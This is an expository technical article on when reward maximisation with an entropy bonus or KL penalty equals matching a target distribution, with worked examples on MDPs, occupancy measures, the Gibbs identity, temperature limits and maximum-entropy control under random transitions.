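# When maximising reward with an entropy or KL term is the same as matching a target distribution

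## Rewards, policies and distances between distributions

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. In the simplest version, the agent maximises only the expected total. Many methods add a second term, either an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to act at random, or a KL penalty, which discourages it from departing from a fixed way of behaving. With either term, the objective can also be read as making the agent's behaviour follow a particular probability distribution, the target distribution, whose shape comes from the reward.

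Researchers in several fields arrived at this second reading separately. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning around 2010, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it in the 2020s. How far the two readings agree depends on what the agent controls and what the distribution is over.

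### A machine that runs fast or slow

A workshop machine is either up or down each morning. When it is up, the operator can run it slow, which earns 1 and leaves it up the next day, or fast, which earns 2 but leaves it down the next day half the time. When it is down, the operator can only repair it, which earns 0 and brings it back up.

The states are up and down, the actions are fast, slow and repair, and the rewards are the earnings. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, such as the one-half chance of going down after a fast day. Together with a starting state, here up, these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that tomorrow depends on the past only through today's state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A problem with only one state is just a choice among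 actions, and is usually called a bandit (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats language models similarly, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, for example up, fast, down, repair, up, slow. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin between fast and slow whenever the machine is up. This trajectory then has probability ½ (the coin picks fast) × ½ (the machine goes down) × ½ (the coin picks slow) = 1/8, since the repair steps are certain. In general, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes it,

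$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The agent owns only the $\pi$ factors. The others belong to the environment, and no policy can change them.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the return for the three days above is 2 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.64. One can also read the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the run ends. Levine builds this into the dynamics by sending every action to a dead-end state with probability $1-\gamma$. Over an unlimited run, the expected return $J(\pi)$ is 5 for always slow, 7.14 for always fast and 6.25 for the coin-tosser.

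### Entropy and three measures of distance

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. A 90/10 split has entropy 0.325, and an outcome that is certain has entropy 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken over only one of the distributions. Let $\pi$ be the agent's distribution and $q$ the target. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)=\sum \pi\log(\pi/q)$, averages over samples from the agent. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)=\sum q\log(q/\pi)$, averages over samples from the target. Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm: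 $\chi^2(\pi,q)=\sum \pi^2/q - 1$.

| Agent | Target | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 9.81 |

In the second row, the agent gives zero probability to an outcome that the target includes, so forward KL is infinite while reverse KL stays finite. Reverse KL still penalises the omission. The missing outcome's own term is zero, but the total rises to 0.693 because the remaining outcome is twice as likely as it should be. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, therefore overstates the difference when it concludes that under reverse KL a policy "can collapse to a single mode without penalty" (a mode is one of several peaks in a distribution). By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can differ from its target by more than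 $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, whichever direction of KL is used. For example, a KL of 0.02 in either direction keeps every probability within 0.1 of the target. *TMPO* presents this as a diversity guarantee that only forward KL provides. The guarantee specific to forward KL is that, whenever it is finite, the policy gives some probability to every outcome the target includes.

Textbooks often label reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that these labels describe what happens when the fitted distribution cannot match the target. They saw the expected contrast when they fitted a bell curve with two parameters, but minimising either divergence came close to the target when they fitted a flexible distribution that could set each outcome's probability separately.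 If the agent can match the target exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero when it does.

Reverse KL is almost the same in the third row as in the first, but chi-squared is fifteen times larger, because the agent takes an action 10% of the time that the other distribution takes once in a thousand. If the other distribution is the policy that produced a dataset, the agent often takes an action for which the data hold hardly any examples, yet reverse KL barely increases. Huang and colleagues measure coverage, meaning how well the data represent the agent's actions, by the agent's average probability ratio, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$. That average equals 1 plus chi-squared, so it is 1.64 in the first row and 10.81 in the third. (They put a factor of ½ in front of chi-squared; *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022)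 uses the more common form given here.) Chi-squared can be large even when KL is small, but a small chi-squared guarantees a small KL, through the bound $\mathrm{KL}\le\ln(1+\chi^2)$ in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026).

### When a KL penalty is an entropy bonus

The fixed policy from which a KL penalty measures departure is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the weight on the penalty is $\beta$, or temperature. Suppose there are $k$ actions and the reference gives each of them probability $1/k$. Then

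$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a) + \log k = \log k - H(\pi).$$

The first row of the table confirms this, since 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. So for a single choice, subtracting $\beta$ times the KL penalty is the same as adding $\beta$ times the entropy, apart from a constant $\beta\log k$, which does not depend on the policy.

When the reference is not uniform, a term that depends on the policy replaces $\log k$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the general form, in which minus the KL equals the entropy plus the average of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ under the agent's policy. This average acts as extra reward for actions that are more likely under the reference. Levine can therefore assume a uniform reference without loss of generality and fold any other into the reward.

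With several states, the gap between the two objectives can depend on the policy. The $\log k$ term depends on the number of actions $k$ in the current state, and the machine has two actions when up and one when down. Summed over a discounted run, the gap is 3.47β for always slow and 2.48β for always fast, because the fast policy spends less time in the up state, the only one with a choice. The two objectives are therefore exactly interchangeable only if every state has the same number of actions or the reward is corrected for the difference.

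### Four things a policy distributes over

Strictly, a policy is only a set of distributions over actions, one for each state. These distributions are the first thing a target can specify, for example 70% slow and 30% fast when the machine is up.

The same policy and the dynamics together also produce a distribution over whole trajectories, the $p(\tau)$ above. A target distribution over trajectories assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, including the parts that the environment determines.

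Often only the finished object matters, such as a molecule, a proof or a sentence. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in it, so the distribution over objects can differ considerably from the distribution over trajectories. Suppose an agent fills a bag with two beads, choosing red or blue by a fair coin flip each time. All four sequences have probability ¼, but the distribution over bags is not uniform, because two sequences lead to the bag with one bead of each colour, giving it probability ½. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with the distribution over outcomes and aims to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward.

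Finally there are the states that the agent visits along the way. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes control like this, with an agent that acts so as to move the distribution of its sensory inputs toward a preferred one. For a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard tool is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

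$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, after $t$ steps, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. For the coin-tossing operator, the shares are 5/12 slow, 5/12 fast and 2/12 repair. Always choosing fast gives 5/7 fast and 2/7 repair.

### Expected return is linear in occupancy

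Occupancy is useful because it turns expected return into a plain weighted sum:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\omega_\pi(s,a).$$

The proof, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out, only changes the order of summation. Expected return adds up over time steps the reward of each pair times its probability at that step. Collect the terms for each pair first, and what multiplies the reward is the occupancy. For the coin-tosser the sum is 1 × 5/12 + 2 × 5/12 + 0 × 2/12 = 1.25, and dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.2$ gives back the 6.25 from before. (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$, so that return is the weighted sum with nothing to divide by.)

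Return is not linear in the policy itself. Averaging the action probabilities of always slow and always fast gives the coin-tosser, whose return of 6.25 is higher than the two policies' average return of 6.07. Averaging their occupancies instead gives exactly the average return. The policy that produces this averaged occupancy runs fast 5/12 of the time when the machine is up, which is the occupancy of fast divided by the total occupancy of the up state.

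Not every set of shares is an occupancy. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from the start or from earlier transitions, and the Bellman flow equations express this as

$$\omega(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\,F(s),$$

where $\omega(s)$ is the total share of state $s$ across its actions, $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting there, and $F(s)$ is the inflow: the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's share times the probability that it leads to $s$. Any set of non-negative shares that satisfies them is reachable, meaning that some policy produces it, and the division above recovers that policy, as *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) notes. For the machine they reduce to one condition besides the shares summing to one: the share of repair is 0.4 times the share of fast.

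The reachable occupancies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, so it always has a maximum at a corner, and any reason to randomise must come from another term. Both the entropy of the occupancy and its KL divergence from an expert's occupancy are curved, as *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out, and can have their optimum in the interior. No fixed table of rewards reproduces a curved term everywhere. Milosevic and Scherf derive the reward that stands in for occupancy entropy at a given policy, $-(\log\omega_\pi(s,a)+1)$, which changes with the policy.

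### Three questions

A regularised reward objective matches a target distribution in a strong sense if it equals the target-matching objective for every policy, up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. The two objectives then rank all policies the same way, including the mediocre ones that training passes through. Sharing a best policy is a weaker property. For a single choice, maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent in the strong sense to minimising the reverse KL to a suitable target. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) compares minimising the divergence from a target with maximising the average log-probability that the target assigns to the agent's outcomes. These objectives differ by the entropy of the agent's distribution, which is enough to give them different solutions. If the target assigns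 probabilities of 70% and 30% to two outcomes, the average log-probability is highest when the agent always picks the likelier outcome, while the divergence is lowest when the agent matches the 70/30 split.

The target distribution may also be unreachable. Suppose someone wants the machine up half the time and down half the time. Always running fast keeps it down for 2/7 of the discounted time, the most any policy can achieve, so the reverse KL to the even split cannot fall below 0.095. The objective is still well defined and has a best policy, but that policy does not have the target distribution. Here the dynamics prevent a match. A model too rigid to represent the target can also prevent one, as with the bell curve of GX-Chen and colleagues.

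Matching a target distribution perfectly does not show that it was the right target. Take two finished designs with rewards 1 and 2. A target proportional to reward gives them probabilities 0.33 and 0.67. A target proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, the form that a KL penalty with a uniform reference produces, gives 0.27 and 0.73 at β = 1, and at β = 0.1 it gives the better design more than 99.99%. Someone who wants a varied shortlist should therefore choose a different target from someone who wants only the best design. If the reward of 2 was a measurement error, an agent that matches the target exactly will sample that design with the wrong probability.

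## One decision with a KL penalty: the exact identity

An agent has to choose one of three options, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the best option is also the one it takes least often. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with β = 1 for now. Copying the reference gives 0.6, since the average reward is 0.6 and the penalty is zero. Always taking the third option earns 2 but costs a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.303, which leaves −0.303. The best policy lies somewhere in between, and a few lines of algebra find it.

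### The derivation

Both terms of $J$ are averages over the agent's own choices, so they fit under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\left[r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The reward $r$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function, $Z=\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$, and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

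$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta).$$

Replacing the denominator by $Z\pi^*(a)$ and taking $Z$ out of the logarithm gives the identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The distribution $\pi^*$ tilts the reference towards reward by multiplying each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then dividing by the sum of these products, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the three products are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739, so $Z$ is 2.326, $\log Z$ is 0.844 and $\pi^*$ is (0.215, 0.467, 0.318).

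No step assumed that $\pi$ was a good policy. $Z$ depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on $\pi$, so the penalised reward and β times the divergence from $\pi^*$ always add up to the same number. Here that number is 0.844, apart from rounding:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | $J$ | KL from $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.244 |
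| One third each | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.795 | 0.050 |
| Always the second | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.084 | 0.761 |
| Always the third | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.147 |
| $\pi^*$ | 1.103 | 0.258 | 0.844 | 0 |

The two objectives are equivalent in the strong sense that they rank these five policies, and any others, in the same order. Only $\pi^*$ makes the divergence zero, so it is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives the corollary that a policy falls short of the best possible $J$ by exactly β times its KL from $\pi^*$.

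The factor β in that corollary matters when judging a trained policy by its score, because when β is small, a policy can score very close to the maximum and still be quite unlike the target. At β = 1, a shortfall of 0.02 from the maximum means a KL of 0.02, so by Pinsker's inequality the policy is close to the target. At β = 0.01, the same shortfall means a KL of 2, which is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything.

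### What the identity needs

$Z$ must be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many options. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on image generators, replaces the sums with integrals in its proof and notes that a bounded reward is enough. Dymetman gives the weaker condition that the reward be bounded above. Without an upper bound, $Z$ can be infinite. For example, suppose the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reference picks option $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and the reward is $n$. Always taking option $n$ then gives $J = n(1-\beta\log 2)$. If β is below 1.44, this value grows without limit as $n$ grows, $Z$ is infinite, and there is neither a target nor a best policy.

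The policy must also put no probability on options that the reference never takes, because otherwise its KL from the reference is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. The target meets this restriction, because multiplying zero by $\exp(r/\beta)$ leaves zero. An option that is rare under the reference can still become common under $\pi^*$, but adding a fourth option with a reward of 100 and a reference probability of 0 would not change $\pi^*$.

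The temperature β also has to stay fixed. Halving it to 0.5 changes the target distribution to (0.056, 0.332, 0.612), so if β is lowered during training, the target changes too, and scores from different stages are not comparable.

The last requirement is that the reward must not depend on the policy, because otherwise $Z$ would depend on it too and would not be a constant. The penalised reward $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ does depend on the policy, but *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows why ordinary reinforcement learning methods can still optimise it. Differentiating $J$ produces an extra term for the change in the penalised reward, but that term is $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under $\pi$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. An algorithm may therefore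 treat the penalised reward as fixed during each gradient step.

This convenience is particular to the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues contrast it with distributional policy gradients, a method that reduces the forward KL to a target known only up to a constant factor, as $P(a)$. Its updates have the same form as updates that maximise a reward of $P(a)/\pi(a)$. But the average of that reward under $\pi$ is $\sum_a P(a)$ for every policy that gives all options some probability, so there is nothing to maximise.

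### When the agent cannot represent the target

Suppose the agent must always take the same option. None of its three possible policies equals $\pi^*$, but the identity still applies to each of them. Their values of $J$ are −0.693, 0.084 and −0.303, so the best policy is the one that always takes the second option. That option is the most probable under $\pi^*$, though it has neither the highest reward nor the highest probability under the reference policy.

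The best policy in a restricted class is the one with the smallest reverse KL from $\pi^*$, called the projection of $\pi^*$ onto that class. The restriction changes which policy is best but not the order of the remaining policies. The direction of the KL now matters. The forward KL from $\pi^*$ is infinite for all three stick-to-one policies, so it can't distinguish them. The same equality holds for policies defined by a neural network. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a distribution over the random noise fed into a frozen generator, rather than over the outputs.

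*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that combining a restricted class with a small β leads to mode collapse, and illustrates this with an example small enough to compute exactly. The agent writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and receives a reward of 1 if the first and last match and 0 otherwise. The reference produces a match about 35% of the time. When β is small, the target is close to the reference restricted to the nine matching sequences. The agent cannot produce that distribution because its choice of the third symbol can depend on the second but not the first.

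Dymetman optimised $J$ by gradient ascent, starting from the reference. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 held 97% of the probability, since an agent can produce them by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 000 alone held 97%. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. At the smallest values of β, the policy was about 0.67 from the restricted reference by this measure, although another policy in the same class is within about 0.37.

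The identity suggests that the restriction explains only part of this collapse. A policy that spreads over 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's own proportions also matches every time, and it has a smaller KL from the reference than 000 alone, so its $J$ is higher at every β. By Dymetman's figures, these three sequences have about 51% of the restricted reference's probability, so as β approaches zero the best policy in the class should end up at a distance of at most about 0.49. The remaining distance, up to 0.67, arises because gradient ascent fails to find the optimum. Dymetman saw the same kind of failure after lifting the restriction. Although the policy class then included the target, gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed at small β, and starting from a solution for a moderate β largely prevented this.

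### From a target back to a reward

The identity also works backwards. Take any distribution $q$ that is positive wherever the reference is and zero elsewhere, and define

$$r(a) = \beta\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Every target $q$ with the same support as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from some reward. Setting $r = \beta\log(q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ equal to $q$, so $Z = 1$ and $J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)$. This reward is unique up to a constant. If two rewards produce the same target, their values of $\exp(r/\beta)$ differ by the same factor for every option, so the rewards differ by the same amount. Conversely, adding 5 to every reward at $\beta = 1$ multiplies $Z$ by $e^5$ and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

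Suppose someone wants the three options to be chosen equally often. At β = 1, the rewards that achieve this are −0.405, −0.182 and 1.204. The third option gets the largest reward only because the reference rarely chooses it, not because it is preferred to the others. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make a mixture of bell curves the exact optimum, and describes it as a correction that is positive where the reference gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much.

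The reward can also come from the reference itself. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, take $r = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which gives higher reward to outputs that are more likely under the reference. The target is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. In the example with β = 1, squaring the reference probabilities and rescaling gives (0.595, 0.381, 0.024). This shifts probability towards outputs the reference already favoured, without using any outside information about quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines this with an ordinary reward. Adding a multiple of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the reward has the same effect as sharpening or flattening the reference first and then tilting it.

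The converse also shows that, with a KL penalty, a fixed bonus can meet a requirement on the whole distribution, such as that half of all generated texts mention women. Korbak and colleagues wrote that reward maximisation cannot express such a requirement because a reward scores one text at a time, which is true of expected reward alone. In the example, giving the third option a reward of β log 9 = 2.197 and the others 0 changes the target to (0.278, 0.222, 0.5), so the third option comes up half the time. By a result that Dymetman derives from the KL identity described below, no other policy that takes the third option half the time has a smaller KL from the reference.

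The right bonus is hard to find because it depends on how often the reference already succeeds. Dymetman's binary-rewards paper works this out for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A target success rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. β must be infinite if the reference already succeeds 90% of the time. The same β can therefore produce quite different targets in two experiments.

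### Taking the penalty away

With a uniform reference, the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, and the target is $q_\beta$, proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Moving the entropy to the other side of the identity leaves an expression for expected reward alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \beta\log\sum_a \exp(r(a)/\beta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q_\beta) - \beta H(\pi).$$

Maximising expected reward therefore also favours low entropy, so the optimum moves from $q_\beta$ to a policy that always takes the best option. *TMPO* derives this equation for β = 1 but then drops the entropy term and wrongly concludes that maximising reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL. In the example, $q_1$ is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), with an expected reward of 1.575. Always taking the third option gives a higher reward of 2, even though its KL from $q_1$ is 0.408.

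The equation also holds for every positive β. Changing β changes $q_\beta$ but not the left-hand side, so plain reward maximisation does not single out any $q_\beta$ as its target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the pressure to collapse comes from expected return itself and that a KL term only opposes it, and this result supports that diagnosis. For a single choice, the identity gives the exact distribution at which that pressure and the KL penalty balance.

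### Lowering the temperature to zero

When β is very large, the penalty dominates and the target is nearly the reference. As β falls, the target shifts towards the best option:

| β | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.415 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

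The change is fast because the odds between two options depend exponentially on 1/β. $Z$ cancels out of the ratio, so the odds of the third option against the second are (0.1/0.4) × exp(1/β), and the third option overtakes the second when β falls below 0.72. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the multiplier for β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, values typical of reinforcement learning on language models. The result is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. With a penalty that weak, the exact target is practically at its limit as β approaches 0, though a training run may stop long before reaching it.

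As β falls, the KL from the reference approaches a finite limit, the negative logarithm of the reference's probability of the best option. Here the limit is log 10 = 2.303, the KL of a policy that always takes the third option.

Suppose the rewards are instead 0, 2 and 2, so that the second and third options tie. Without a penalty, any split between them is optimal. With any positive β, the target keeps them in the reference's ratio of four to one, because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. As β goes to zero, the target approaches (0, 0.8, 0.2), which is the reference restricted to the best options. The optimal policies therefore converge to a single policy, even though the problem at β = 0 has infinitely many solutions. If there are infinitely many options and none has the highest reward, there may be no limiting policy.

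The limit cannot replace the target in the identity. At any positive β, the target gives the first option some probability and the limit gives it none, so the reverse KL from the target to the limit is infinite. The forward KL does go to zero as β shrinks. Dymetman proves this for binary rewards and notes that an agent that gives every option some probability could minimise the forward KL to the limit, but not the reverse.

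When β is close to 0, a small advantage in reward outweighs a large difference in how a policy distributes its probability. In an example from the same paper, the reference policy spreads its probability over five options, of which three earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. One policy earns 1 on 93% of its choices and is otherwise close to the restricted reference, with a total variation distance of 0.07. Another earns 1 on 98% of its choices but puts most of its probability on a single option, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy has the higher $J$ when β is below about 0.064. Ranking the policies by $J$ still agrees exactly with ranking them by reverse KL to the target, but at such small β neither ranking is a good guide to which policy is closer to the target in total variation.

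### Where the identity comes from

Physicists knew this result long before anyone used it to train agents. The Gibbs variational principle states that $\log Z$ is the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]/\beta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $-\log Z$ corresponds to a free energy. Statisticians use the same decomposition to approximate Bayesian posteriors, so one can also read the reference as a prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence. In reinforcement learning, Brian Ziebart derived the exponential form in 2010 for the entropy bonus, which is the case with a uniform reference. Korbak and colleagues proved the equivalence for language models in 2022 and noted that an earlier paper on fine-tuning had stated the optimal policy without deriving it.

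Dymetman's 2026 derivation gets the identity from a more general one that compares two temperatures. Let $\pi^*_1$ and $\pi^*_2$ be the targets at $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, with partition functions $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Then for any policy with a finite expected reward and a finite KL from either target,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_2) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*_1) = \log\frac{Z_2}{Z_1} - \left(\frac{1}{\beta_2}-\frac{1}{\beta_1}\right)\mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

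As $\beta_1$ goes to infinity, $\pi^*_1$ approaches the reference policy and $Z_1$ approaches 1, so the identity reduces to the one for a single temperature. The general form also shows that when β changes, the change in a policy's divergence from the target depends on the policy only through its expected reward. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the reference policy's KL from the target from 0.244 to 0.988, and reduces the KL of the policy that always takes the third option from 1.147 to 0.490.

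## Many steps and random transitions: maximum-entropy control

In a run of $T$ steps, the agent collects a reward and pays the KL penalty at every step, so it maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus at each step. The single-choice identity suggests a target distribution in which each trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its total reward divided by β. When transitions are random, the agent cannot match this target, because the reweighting also changes the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not control.

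### Treating success as evidence

Levine reaches this target by inference, that is, by working out what probably happened given some evidence. Each step gets an extra yes-or-no variable, the optimality variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which equals 1 with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\beta)$. No reward can then be above zero, or this would not be a probability. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the bound from all of them fixes the problem, and it leaves the ranking of policies alone as long as all runs have the same length. The evidence is that every optimality variable equals 1. By Bayes' rule, trajectories then have the posterior distribution

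$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(s_1)\prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\beta).$$

Suppose we run the reference policy many times and, after each step, keep each run with probability $\exp(r/\beta)$. The runs that remain at the end are samples from $p^*$, and $Z$ is the fraction that remain. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this gradual tilting with a stricter filter that keeps a run only if it ends in success.

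To find the posterior's action probabilities, Levine works backwards from the last step. Let $m_t(s,a)$ be the probability that a run survives from step $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m_t(s)$ be the same probability before the agent has chosen. These are the backward messages, and they satisfy

$$m_t(s,a)=\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[m_{t+1}(s')],\qquad m_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,m_t(s,a),$$

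where $s'$ is the next state and the message after the last step is 1. Among the surviving runs that pass through $s$ at step $t$, the share that take action $a$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,m_t(s,a)/m_t(s)$.

Logarithms turn the messages into values on the scale of the reward. Write $Q=\beta\log m_t(s,a)$ and $V=\beta\log m_t(s)$. Then

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta),$$

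which is the $\beta\log Z$ of the single choice with $Q$ in place of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would take the largest $Q$ here. This "soft" value lies between the average $Q$ under the reference and the largest one, and approaches the largest as β shrinks.

### Deterministic transitions: an exact match

If each action leads to one known next state, the average over $s'$ disappears and $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$. Suppose the agent first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then makes a second choice. The two options earn 2 and 0 after left, and both earn 1 after right. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the soft value is 1.434 after left and 1 after right. The resulting policy goes left with probability 0.607 and then takes the option that earns 2 with probability 0.881, so the best run has probability 0.534.

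The target assigns the first run the same probability, since the four runs have weights $e^2$, 1, $e$ and $e$, and $e^2$ is 0.534 of their total. The probabilities of the other three runs also match, so the agent has reproduced the whole trajectory distribution one step at a time, and its KL from the target is zero. The same holds for any deterministic problem with a fixed starting state if the policy can depend on the time step.

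Left has the higher soft value, although both sides average 1 under the reference. The higher value is justified because the agent makes the second choice itself and can favour the better option.

### Random transitions: the lucky survivors

Now suppose the second step is random instead of chosen. A safe action earns −3. A risky action leads to a good state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a bad state worth −10 with probability 0.9, so it earns −9 on average. Again β = 1, and each action has probability 0.5 under the reference policy.

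If 10,000 runs go through the filter, the reference policy takes the safe action in 5,000 of them, and about 249 of those pass. It takes the risky action in the other 5,000. All 500 lucky runs pass, and almost none of the 4,500 unlucky ones do. About 67% of the runs that pass therefore took the risky action, so a policy that copies them will take it with probability 0.67, even though the risky action's average reward is 6 lower.

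The inference is correct, since most runs that went well did take the risk, but those runs were also unusually lucky. More than 99.9% of the survivors that took the risky action reached the good state, compared with 10% of all runs that took it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in agents that plan by conditioning on reaching a goal, where the posterior favours trajectories that reach the goal by luck.

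In the recursion, the bias comes from an average taken inside the logarithm:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s')/\beta)\right].$$

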